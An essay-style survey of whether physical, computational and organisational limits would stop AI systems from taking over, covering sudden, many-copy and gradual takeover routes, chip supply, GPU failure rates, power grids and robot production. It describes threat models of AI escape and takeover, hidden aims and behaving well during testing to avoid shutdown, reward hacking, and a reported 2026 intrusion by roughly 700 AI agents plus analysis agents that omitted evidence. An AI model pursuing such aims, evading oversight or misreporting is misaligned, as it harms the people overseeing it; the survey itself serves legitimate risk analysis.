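# Practical limits on AI systems that act outside their intended scope

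## The existential-risk argument and the limits said to answer it

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. Several philosophers and computer scientists argue that artificial intelligence could cause one. A common reply is that AI faces practical limits, since a system that exceeds its assigned task or hides an aim of its own still needs computers, electricity, money, access, time and usually human help.

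Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, disputes the existential-risk argument in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. He says the argument wrongly assumes that a machine can have limitless general intelligence, that it would have human-like motives such as self-preservation, and that superior calculation would give it unlimited physical power. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024) presents an earlier version of this position as three connected fallacies.

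Georgia Tech's summary of the article describes an apparent counterexample to Mueller's argument, a boat-racing video game in which an AI found that circling the course earned more points than winning the race. Mueller attributes this to a flaw in the reward structure, which programmers can correct, and not to the machine having a will of its own. He adds that a runaway system would need robots, a power source and infrastructure, and that physics limits what any machine can compute. He proposes regulating AI sector by sector, with copyright law covering data scraping, for example, and the Food and Drug Administration covering medical uses.

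### The argument in premises

The argument that Mueller opposes has many formulations. Most of them reduce to four steps:

1. Some AI systems become very capable.
2. Some of these systems pursue aims that their makers did not intend.
3. Such systems gain power over people, despite resistance.
4. The loss of human power is permanent, and amounts to an existential catastrophe.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) gives a similar short version of the argument, condensed from Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith's version has six premises and covers the period up to 2070. It concentrates on systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would allow them to do. In April 2021 Carlsmith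 put the chance of catastrophe in this way at about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised it to above 10 per cent. He describes these figures as subjective and unstable.

Practical limits matter most between Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises. In the fourth, AI systems seek power in unintended ways and together do, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage. In the fifth, this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. Carlsmith calls the move from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial". Whether a system succeeds depends on the strength of the opposition as well as on its own ability. A system that beats the best individual workers may still lose to the best human organisations, particularly if they have good AI of their own.

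Other sceptics dispute the second step. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this settles what an agent will do. Money would serve most people's goals too, but few of them rob banks, because they also care about other things. He writes that the argument requires AI systems to pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity, and he finds that the leading arguments fail to establish this. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, similarly suggests that a system could be good at making a company profitable without taking every opportunity, however extreme, to increase its profits. An appeal to practical limits can leave this dispute open, because it concerns whether a system that does seek power could get enough of it.

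In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reduce the argument to two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. They identify four main ways humanity might survive. Under "technical plateau", scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, and under "cultural plateau", humanity bans the necessary research. Either would defeat the first premise. The second premise fails under "alignment", where the systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity, and under "oversight", where people reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy it.

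Practical limits can count against either premise. Cappelen and colleagues define an "extremely powerful" system as one with the capabilities required to threaten humanity's survival. A brilliant planner that cannot secure electricity or machinery never becomes extremely powerful by that definition, so the first premise fails. Neither plateau story describes this case, because the obstacle is a lack of resources rather than a scientific barrier to intelligence or a ban. Permissions, monitoring and shutdown fit more easily under oversight, so they count against the second premise. In the four-step form above, all of these limits bear on step three.

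The four stories also yield a simple calculation. Humanity is destroyed only if every layer of protection fails, so the probability of destruction is the product of four failure probabilities, each conditional on the failure of the layers before it. If each layer has a 50 per cent chance of holding, the result is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. It rises to about 66 per cent if each layer has only a 10 per cent chance of holding, and falls to 0.01 per cent if each has a 90 per cent chance. Because the result depends almost entirely on these inputs, the conditional structure is more useful than the numbers. A system that has got past one safeguard is more likely to get past the next, so estimating the strength of each practical limit separately and multiplying the results will probably overstate their combined protection.

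Whether a limit holds is largely a question about causes and forecasts, and much of the public disagreement is about these too. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to extract the premises behind opinions that guests expressed on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The two sides seldom disagreed about current facts. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree on what the technology can do now, but they differ over how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. One podcast is a narrow sample, and the reasons guests give on air may not be why they hold their views. One of LeCun's reasons for optimism is that he expects breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry, so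 that no single actor keeps a decisive lead. This is a good reply to scenarios in which one system dominates, but a much weaker reply to scenarios involving many systems.

### Three versions of the argument

In a sudden takeover, a single AI gains decisive power through superior intelligence. For example, a system inside one company might redesign itself over a few weeks and then invent a weapon that no state can counter. Grace's outline of the case for concern includes this rapid route, through either exceptional skill at technology and strategy or a cycle of self-improvement. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) treats it as the conventional picture and labels it "decisive". It is also the version closest to the idea Mueller argues against, which Georgia Tech describes as an all-powerful and fully autonomous superintelligence.

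A takeover could also come from large numbers of capable AI systems, none of them a genius, acting together over months or years with some human help. Suppose someone steals a model's weights, the file of numbers needed to run it. Thousands of copies could then work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, a terminal or a payment account. They might earn money online, pay people to run errands and gradually gain power over important suppliers. Cappelen and colleagues call the general idea "supernumerosity" and imagine millions of human-level AIs controlling large parts of the economy and of weapons systems. Carlsmith makes the same point with chimpanzees, which have no say in how the world goes even though no single human or institution rules it. The copies would have to cooperate, however, and Carlsmith allows that AI systems with different aims might compete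 with one another as well as with people.

In the last version, gradual loss of control, people transfer work and decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back. This may happen without an attack. A tax authority might let agents draft its rulings, then issue them, then hear the appeals, while the staff who knew how to do the work retire. If most institutions do the same, nobody may be left with the skill or authority to reverse it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* describes a broader "accumulative" route, in which smaller ethical and social harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. Grace outlines another gradual route, in which AI systems come to control the future because their intelligence makes power and resources more available to them than to people.

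An objection that defeats one of these versions may be irrelevant to another. For example, the need for robots is a serious obstacle for an AI system trying to run a factory alone, but it hardly matters when an institution has already asked a system to run its affairs and supplies the staff to carry out the instructions.

### Scope violations, hidden aims and kinds of catastrophe

A system's intended scope is the tasks, resources and systems that people have authorised it to work on or use. A scope violation is any action outside that scope, whether or not a lasting aim motivates it. A hidden aim is a goal that a system pursues across tasks and conceals from the people responsible for the system. Evidence of a scope violation need not be evidence of a hidden aim, though it is often taken as such.

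An incident in July 2026 shows the difference. Hendrix (2026) recounts in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion into its infrastructure and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI then wrote that the intrusion was the work of its own models, which were running with reduced refusals of hacking requests. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), outside investigators identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Researchers at Redwood Research and METR, two organisations that study AI risk, found that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

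This was a large-scale scope violation, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim in Georgia Tech's January 2026 summary that AI does not currently act autonomously. It does not follow that the agents had a hidden aim. A commenter on Maarten Boudry's newsletter distinguishes the objectives that people set for a system, however complex, from the goals of evolved creatures, which carry over from one setting to another and include self-preservation. On that view, the attack came from objectives that people had set. The distinction is fair, but a system could have a hidden aim without an evolved instinct. Carlsmith worries that a system with a long-term objective has a reason to stay in operation, because it can achieve little once switched off, and therefore a reason to behave well during testing. Transcripts may not settle which explanation is right. MINT Research notes that the AI agents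 that helped to analyse the incident repeatedly omitted evidence, made errors and were overconfident.

The difference affects which limits are relevant. A permission check may stop an agent that overreaches carelessly but fail against one that plans around it. Losing track of long plans does little to prevent a single violation, but it handicaps a system that must conceal a goal for months.

Extinction and lasting loss of power also need separate treatment. Cappelen and colleagues distinguish extinction, near-extinction, a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, and a loss of control in which AI systems hold political power but leave people considerable freedom in private life. They count only the first three as existential, so their probabilities exclude loss of control, which the definition at the start of this section includes if it is permanent. The choice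 of definition matters for practical limits because remote islands and underground shelters make it harder to kill everyone but do very little to help people recover control of governments, armies or power grids.

### How to test a limit

Limits can be physical, technical or organisational. Physical limits come from matter and energy, and include the time it takes to build and move things. Technical limits come from the systems themselves and the software around them, such as errors that accumulate over a long task or a password an agent lacks. Organisational limits come from the rules and habits of institutions, such as a bank's identity check or a manager's approval. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses the expectation that people will have several chances to step in as the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. This expectation draws on all three kinds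 of limit.

A limit might prevent a given outcome, delay it, make it harder to bring about, or make it visible to someone who can act. These effects are easily confused, especially delay and prevention. Cappelen and colleagues argue that small risks to survival accumulate over a few thousand years. For illustration, a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year leaves only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years. Delay can still be very valuable if people use the time to build better defences. Visibility helps only if somebody is watching and has the authority and means to respond.

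The next question is whether the limit would still bind a more capable system. Carlsmith warns against assuming that a system that is merely better than humans has every physically possible form of competence, so "more capable" should not mean all-powerful. The same question applies to many copies of a system, which can divide the work and make many attempts, and to a system with willing human helpers, who have hands, bank accounts and legal identities.

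A chatbot with no tools can only produce text for the person in the conversation. It has no browser, no payment account and no way to copy its own weights, so it cannot act directly and must rely on a person to follow its instructions. This makes acting on the physical world slower and harder, because each step must wait for someone to read the text and carry it out, and that person has to supply the labour and equipment. At least one person can also see the plan, although they may not understand it or may not want to report it.

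A more capable chatbot that still has no tools could do more through text alone, because it would give better instructions and argue more persuasively. Running many copies would also reach more people willing to act on that text. If one user in 100,000 would carry out a dangerous request (an invented figure), a million separate conversations would reach about ten such people. The copies could not easily coordinate them, because without tools one conversation has no channel to another except through the users. A willing helper removes most of the remaining protection by pasting the chatbot's text into a terminal and returning the results, which in effect gives it tools. The limit then depends on that person's patience and on whatever controls apply to the computer.

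A chatbot's lack of tools may do little to prevent a gradual loss of control. An official who adopts the chatbot's recommendation in every case has handed over the decisions, even though the official still signs the letters.

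## Limits set by physics, calculation and prediction

Some limits would remain even if an AI system had every tool and helper it could use. Mueller cites Bekenstein's bound, Bremermann's limit and Landauer's limit, three results in physics that cap what any machine can store or compute. These caps are so far above what existing computers can do that other obstacles, such as hard-to-predict chaotic systems and slow experiments, matter much sooner.

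### Physical ceilings on computing

Jacob Bekenstein's 1981 bound limits the information a region of space can hold. A sphere of radius R containing energy E holds at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For a kilogram of matter in a sphere 10 cm in radius, the bound is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits, whereas a one-terabyte file of model weights holds 8 × 10¹² bits.

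In 1962, Hans-Joachim Bremermann argued that a computer of mass m can process at most mc²/h bits a second, where h is Planck's constant. This maximum, known as Bremermann's limit, is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram. *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on the blog Nintil, points out that heat, data transfer and the properties of materials would keep a real computer far below this limit. Only a black hole could approach it, so it has little bearing on the near future.

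Rolf Landauer's 1961 limit is the closest of the three to present-day engineering. Erasing a bit reduces two possible states of a memory cell to one. This lowers the cell's entropy, so the cell must release enough heat to raise the entropy of its surroundings by at least as much. The minimum is kT ln 2 per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A machine drawing 700 watts at that temperature could therefore erase at most about 2.4 × 10²³ bits a second.

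Nvidia's H100, an AI accelerator that draws up to 700 watts, performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit arithmetic operations a second. Each operation erases many bits. If it erased a thousand, which is a round guess, the same power would allow about 240,000 times as many operations before the chip reached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Newer accelerators are faster and draw more power, but they are also far from the limit. The limit applies only to erasure, so a computer that ran reversibly could in principle avoid much of this energy use.

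The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts. Nobody knows how much computing it does, and *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, gives estimates from 10¹¹ to 10⁴³ operations a second. Whatever the true figure, physics permits human-level intelligence at 20 watts, and a 100-megawatt data centre draws five million times as much. Developers will run short of electricity or chips well before they reach Landauer's limit.

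### Searching through plans

Physical limits rule out planning by checking every possibility. Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, bases an argument against existential risk on this point. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives the example of a chess player who has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit and using a single bit for each sequence, would need more than a million years to list them. Ordinary language has far more possibilities. If each word of a 500-word answer could be any of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers.

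Heylighen imagines an AI system that tries to remove every obstacle to its goal. The obstacles would include hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs, meteorites and every living person. The system would need a strategy for each, and the strategies would interfere with one another. For example, replacing wood with metal deals with termites but increases the risk of rust. He concludes that no system could complete this task, however intelligent, and that such scenarios are "astronomically implausible".

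The first conclusion is right, but the second does not follow from it. A system that seeks power only has to remove enough of the obstacles it actually faces, not every possible one. Computers have played chess better than the best humans since 1997 without examining 30⁶⁰ sequences, because they use learned or programmed rules of thumb to ignore most moves. Heylighen himself explains that language models avoid the explosion of possibilities similarly, by going straight to the next steps that their training makes plausible.

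Heylighen also claims that these learned shortcuts carry human values with them, so that a language model asked to design a paperclip factory would never propose using human bodies as raw material. If so, that is a reason to doubt that AI systems will seek power, but it leaves open how much they could get if they did. The claim is also doubtful as a general rule, since a program trained only to win at chess learns which moves to ignore without learning any ethics. Heylighen himself makes an exception for agents that can copy themselves, because selection among the copies could favour values that conflict with human ones.

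### Chaos and the prediction horizon

A plan also depends on forecasts, and some forecasts get little better with more intelligence. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. An initial error δ₀ becomes δ₀ exp(λt) after time t, where λ is the growth rate, and the forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some tolerance Δ. The prediction horizon is therefore

t ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

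The error doubles every (ln 2)/λ. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately extends the prediction horizon by (ln 1000)/λ, which is about ten doubling times, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Extending it by another ten doubling times would require another thousandfold improvement, or a millionfold in all.

AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* considers a ball bouncing without friction between three round discs. The discs have a radius R of 2 cm and stand L = 5 cm apart. If the ball arrives slightly to one side of its intended path, it hits the curved surface at a slightly different angle, and its direction after the bounce is off by twice that difference. By the next disc, its distance from the intended path has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R, which is 5. An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, and the ball can then miss a disc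 it should have hit in the centre. A player whose aim was a thousand times better would gain only about four more bounces, and quantum mechanics prevents anyone from aiming much more finely than the width of an atom.

Heninger and Johnson (2023) conclude in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that some predictions would be impossible even with unlimited thinking power. Their standard example is the weather, where they say simulations do worse than historical averages after about ten days. The logarithmic formula may even overstate how far ahead the weather can be predicted, because small-scale errors in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones. In idw's *The limits of weather forecasting* (2024), the meteorologist Michael Riemer estimates that cutting the uncertainty in the starting conditions by 80 to 90 per cent would bring forecasts to their intrinsic limit.

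Recent work with AI weather models has complicated this example. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) used GraphCast, a model trained on past weather records, to search for better starting conditions. Vonich and Hakim ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error, and repeated the process. Across 732 start times in 2020, this reduced the error at ten days by an average of 86 per cent. In a smaller set of 61 longer runs, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days, more than twice the conventional limit of about two weeks.

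This is weaker evidence against the limit than it first appears. The method needs data on the later weather to find the right starting conditions, so it can't yet produce a real forecast. GraphCast's grid was also too coarse to represent the small-scale processes in which errors should grow fastest. When the researchers gave the improved starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by only 21 per cent at best, on day four.

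Some of the original improvement evidently came from compensating for GraphCast's own faults. A follow-up paper by Vonich and Hakim, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), found that adjusting GraphCast itself improved its forecasts about as much as adjusting the starting conditions did. They then kept a change to the starting conditions only if it also helped Pangu-Weather. This narrowed the gap between the two models' average improvements from 64 per cent to 10 per cent. The two-week limit may be too low, but nobody has shown how to forecast beyond it without already knowing the later weather.

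Chaos most undermines scenarios in which an AI system sets off a long, delicate chain of events. AI Impacts gives the example of a system that says something to its operator to change the operator's tone of voice in the next conversation, which leads step by step to factories that can kill everyone. No intelligence could make the predictions this plan requires. Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain would also make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over a person. They accept, however, that the averages of a chaotic system are sometimes predictable even when individual events are not. A system that sends a fraudulent message to a million people, for example, needs only a rough idea of how many will reply.

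### Predicting better than an opponent

The usual reply is that an AI system doesn't need perfect predictions to win a contest, only better ones than its opponents, who are also affected by chaos. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, adds that if unpredictability made effective planning impossible, it would rule out human success as well. The post contends that a sceptic could rescue the argument from chaos only by showing that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world, and that there is no good reason to believe they have.

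An agent can also control a chaotic system or avoid it. A double pendulum swings unpredictably, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. Professional pinball players catch the ball on their flippers and aim for ramps that return it to them, so they rarely have to predict a long series of bounces. A LessWrong commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* similarly argues that a capable system would choose plans that do not depend on unpredictable things. Another, commenting on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, argues that the more an agent can control outcomes, the less it needs long-range forecasts.

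AI Impacts accepts much of this. It compares tic-tac-toe, which people already play perfectly, with chess, where machines have far surpassed them, and pinball, where nobody can plan many bounces ahead. An AI system's advantage in a real struggle for power would depend on how much of that struggle resembles chess. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters less for long-term goals, citing Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They infer that people with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligent system. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. It adds that the Swedish figures might only mean that chief executives also need other qualities, such as charisma.

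A small advantage in each round of a contest can be decisive if there are enough rounds. A side with a 55 per cent chance of winning each round has about an 84 per cent chance of winning a majority of 101 independent rounds. Financial trading and hacking are often like this, since a failed attempt may do little harm to the trader or attacker, who can try again. This favours takeover by many copies, which can make thousands of attempts. A sudden takeover by one system may be closer to a single round, because a failed attempt would alert everyone and might lead people to shut the system down. A small edge in prediction would then leave it with a large chance of failure.

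The Nintil essay agrees that intelligence has diminishing returns in noisy environments. Its author for a while took this to mean that AI would not be dangerous, but changed his mind because speed and planning could be enough to make it dangerous. He imagines a company like Google whose employees can share thoughts, remember as much as they like and think a hundred times faster than normal. Given enough time, he argues, such a company could threaten humanity without being unusually good at predicting the future.

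People can gradually lose control to an AI system that predicts no better than they do. A finance ministry might hand its economic forecasting to an AI system because the system is as accurate as its economists and much cheaper. Both would still miss most recessions, but this limit on forecasting would not stop the ministry from beginning to depend on the system.

### Waiting for experiments

Scientific and engineering projects face a different delay, because someone has to build things and test them. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, lists five factors that limit what extra intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from humans, and physical laws. He describes a future system that would run as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, but these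 copies would still have to wait for cells to grow. He notes that laboratory work on cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments can take months, and human studies often take years. Many experiments must also run in sequence because each depends on the result of the last.

If waiting takes up a share w of a project and AI makes everything else s times faster, the whole project becomes 1/(w + (1 − w)/s) times faster. For a ten-year project that includes six years of unavoidable waiting, speeding up the other four years of work by a factor of 100 reduces the total to just over six years. Doing that work instantly would save only about two more weeks.

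Amodei, however, expects AI systems to find ways around many of these research delays, for example by developing cell tests that replace some animal experiments. He also thinks that many important discoveries are independent of one another, so many copies could pursue them at once. Some discoveries came late because nobody had thought of the idea. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, he writes, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. A LessWrong commenter on his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* goes further and doubts that anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks are unavoidable.

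One of Amodei's five limits, constraints from humans, would also be weaker for a system that did not share human values. These constraints include legal requirements and the duty not to harm people, which he says would restrain an AI system aligned with human interests. A system indifferent to harm could ignore the rules on clinical trials, but it would still have to wait for experiments on cells to finish.

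Simulation can replace some experiments, and AlphaFold is the best-known case. Determining a protein's structure in a laboratory can take months or years, but AlphaFold can predict one in hours. It learned from structures that laboratories had worked out over several decades, and these contained enough information to make many new experiments unnecessary. The GraphCast experiments also drew on decades of weather records, and a single search for better starting conditions took about four hours on one chip. But the researchers still needed data on the following weeks of weather to know what they were searching for, and those data did not exist until the weather had happened.

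More computing power does not always help, even when a task involves no waiting. Heylighen cites early results from Kirgis and colleagues (2026) in which AI agents did much worse than people on open-ended research questions despite having plenty of computing power. These results may only reflect the abilities of current models, so they are a poor guide to what later models could do.

The need for experiments is a serious problem for sudden takeover scenarios in which an AI system invents a new kind of weapon within weeks. Existing data would not cover such a weapon, and the first design would probably need testing and correction. Many copies of the system working over several years would have time for some of those tests, and they might not need a new weapon at all. If they relied on hacking, they could rehearse an attack on copies of the target's software, where a failed experiment may take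 only a few seconds.

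## Dependence on human labour, electricity and machines

An AI system acts on the physical world through effectors, such as robots, factories or people who follow its instructions. Mueller objects in *Artificial General Intelligence* that proponents of the existential-risk argument take effectors for granted. No matter how well a system calculates, it needs an effector to repair a cable or load a furnace.

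In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that a superintelligent system would presumably recognise its dependence on people and try to preserve humanity, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. People provide AI systems with energy, raw materials, chips and networks, and the systems cannot maintain themselves without this help. Such a system could not survive human extinction until someone had automated mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data-centre construction, cable-laying and the logistics connecting them. Richards and colleagues expect this to take a long time and think each major step would give people a chance to intervene.

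### From the mine to the repair crew

Most AI systems run on graphics processing units, or GPUs. Mines and refineries supply the silicon, copper and small amounts of rarer metals that go into them. Chip factories then print circuits onto silicon wafers. The most advanced chips require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, including Nvidia's H100. Other firms add memory, build servers and ship them to data centres, where technicians install them and replace whatever breaks. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo et al., 2026) reports that Nvidia shipped more than three million GPUs to data centres in 2023. It also reports that operators typically retire the chips after about three years, so the supply has to be continuous.

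Much of this chain depends on unwritten knowledge. AI Impacts points out that each step has only a few key companies, in different parts of the world, and that their engineers learn much of the work from one another. Other organisations have found this expertise difficult to copy. An AI system that had read every published manual would still lack some of this knowledge, and would probably have to learn it by running a factory.

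The data centre also needs an electricity grid, and the grid needs fuel, cable, transformers and people to operate it. Many industries are involved in meeting these needs. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses US government tables that record what 402 industries buy from one another. Mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of output by his figures, but most of the other industries would eventually stop without it.

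How quickly a break in this supply chain would affect an AI system depends on where it happens. If the mines closed, chip factories could keep producing until they used up their stocks of materials. If the chip factories closed, existing processors would keep working for years. A grid failure would stop a data centre as soon as its batteries and generator fuel ran out.

### How long the processors would last

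If production of new processors stopped and 9 per cent of the remaining ones failed every year, a fraction 0.91ᵗ would be left after t years. Half would be gone when 0.91ᵗ = 0.5, or t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.91, which is about 7.3 years.

The 9 per cent figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, which based it on Meta's training of Llama 3. Over 54 days, a cluster of 16,384 H100s had 148 GPU faults and 72 faults in the GPUs' memory. That is 1.34 per cent of the chips, or about 9.1 per cent a year. However, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) counts interruptions to the training job, and a chip that interrupts a job may work again after a reset or repair. The figure therefore probably overstates how many chips Meta lost permanently.

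Cao and colleagues built a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, an older Nvidia GPU, and ran it for a year. They stress-tested the GPUs beforehand, rejected the weak ones and included 10 per cent more than they needed, so that the cluster could absorb failures.

A much longer record of failures comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses data on 19,319 of its GPUs. In 4,220 of them, the first failure was one of two main types. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) notes that technicians often replaced the GPU after either type. If every GPU had run for seven years, the first-failure rate would be about 3.5 per cent a year. Some ran for less time, so the true rate was probably higher.

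According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM's AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, and the vendor had to repair many of the faults.

| Hardware | What counts as a failure | Failures per year | Time until half is gone, without repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's 16,384 H100s | A GPU or memory fault that interrupts training | 9% | 7.3 years |
| Titan's 19,319 GPUs | A first failure of either main type | About 3.5% | About 20 years |
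| IBM's AI clusters | A hardware failure, including repairable ones | 22–46% | 1.1–2.9 years |

These rates measure different things, and the last column assumes that they stay constant and that every failure is permanent. But the IBM figures may be the best guide to what an AI system would face without repair crews, because a broken power supply or cooling pump can make a working processor unusable. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes a cluster of about 2,000 AI accelerators, found that the length of repairs was mainly due to the outside companies that serviced the accelerators.

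Software can work around many of these faults for a while. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a newer training run on 32,000 GPUs, or about 0.84 per server a year. Hardware caused 78 per cent of them. Automated tools detected and removed many faulty servers, but engineers took several days to trace some calculation errors. Removing a server keeps the job running but leaves the cluster smaller, so operators need spares. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, projected that large systems would need 5 to 20 per cent extra capacity to cope with GPU failures. With a 9 per cent annual loss and no repairs, that extra capacity would last between six months and two years.

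After that, an AI system would lose capacity gradually. A single failed GPU can force a large training job to restart, but running a finished model takes far fewer chips. Cao and colleagues ran a small language model on four V100s and a much larger one on sixteen. If half the world's chips failed, roughly half the copies could keep running. A system could also slow the losses by keeping its chips cool. In Titan, where cold air entered from the bottom, GPUs near the top failed more often. Goedecke reports in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that more than 95 per cent of the GPUs in the bottom section survived for three years. He also doubts the popular claim that GPUs last three years at most, which he traces to a social-media post quoting an anonymous Google employee.

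### Why the electricity would fail first

The processors need power, and a grid cannot run for years without people. Generation has to match demand from second to second. Automatic controls handle small changes, but operators have to handle larger ones, and crews have to clear fallen trees and replace damaged equipment. Coal plants need regular deliveries, and gas plants depend on pipelines and compressor stations. Nuclear reactors shut down automatically when their safety systems detect a fault, and then need people to restart them. Hydroelectric dams could run unattended for longer, but other plants on the network would keep failing. If everyone stopped work at once, large parts of the grid would probably fail within days.

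Backup generators would not keep a data centre running for long without fuel deliveries. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre of fuel for each kilowatt-hour. A 100-megawatt data centre would therefore need about 600,000 litres a day, or around 20 tanker loads, and these deliveries would depend on drivers and a working refinery.

Solar panels are a better option because they can last for decades with little attention. An eight-GPU server that draws 10 kilowatts around the clock would need about 50 kilowatts of panels, or 125 ordinary ones, plus batteries for the night. A small system could keep running this way and perhaps salvage chips and panels from abandoned buildings, but the 100-megawatt data centre would need about 1.25 million panels. Salvaged chips would also increase the demand for power, because old chips use much more energy for the same work, as Cao and colleagues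 found with their V100s.

An AI system that survived the failure of the electricity grid would have lost most of its computing power, and it would need robots that were able to find, move and repair equipment before the grid failed. With them, it might rebuild over many years if nobody were left to stop it. A system that aimed to preserve itself would take an enormous risk by relying on this.

### What robots can do now

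*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms, 81,000 four-legged robots and 16,000 humanoids in 2025. They also made 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, most of which were robot vacuum cleaners. Humanoid production had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base. Most humanoids could not do much useful work, and buyers mainly wanted them for research or marketing.

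Industrial arms are stronger and more precise than people, but for most of their history engineers had to program each movement in advance. Binder describes newer systems that can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. He argues that control has been the main obstacle, and points out that people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. He thinks existing hardware will be capable of much more once AI can control it.

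Robots could plausibly replace human workers in warehouses and on assembly lines, but repair work is more varied. A technician in an old power station may have to reach a corroded valve whose correct location is not on any drawing. AI Impacts adds that physical dexterity does not provide skill. Most people have hands that could maintain a chip factory, but few know how to do it, and even an AI system with excellent robots would have to practise.

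Production would also take time to catch up with any sudden improvement in robot skills. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries. Humanoids also need precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. Even if humanoid makers bought the entire current supply of the scarcest types, they could build only about 500,000 robots a year. Making ten million a year would take 40,000 construction workers and then perhaps 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff, so the first large generation of robots would depend on human labour.

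Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If each robot did the work of four people by working day and night, ten million robots would do the work of 40 million people, or about 1 per cent of the world's workforce of roughly 3.5 billion. An AI system would not have to replace everyone, since it has no use for restaurants or schools, but it would need robots with the right skills at every essential point in the supply chain.

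### How fast an automated industry could grow

Denain and Rivière assume in their estimates that people run the factories. They largely set aside the possibility that robots could build more robots, which would speed up production after the first few waves. Binder's article focuses on that possibility. He assumes that AI systems can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost, and argues that they could also operate robots. He then asks how fast an economy could grow if it no longer needed human workers.

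A model with a single product shows how the calculation works. Suppose that industry uses up a fraction a of its output as materials and energy, needs b dollars of machinery and buildings for each dollar of annual output, and loses a fraction δ of that capital to wear each year. If it reinvests everything left over, its growth rate is

g = (1 − a)/b − δ.

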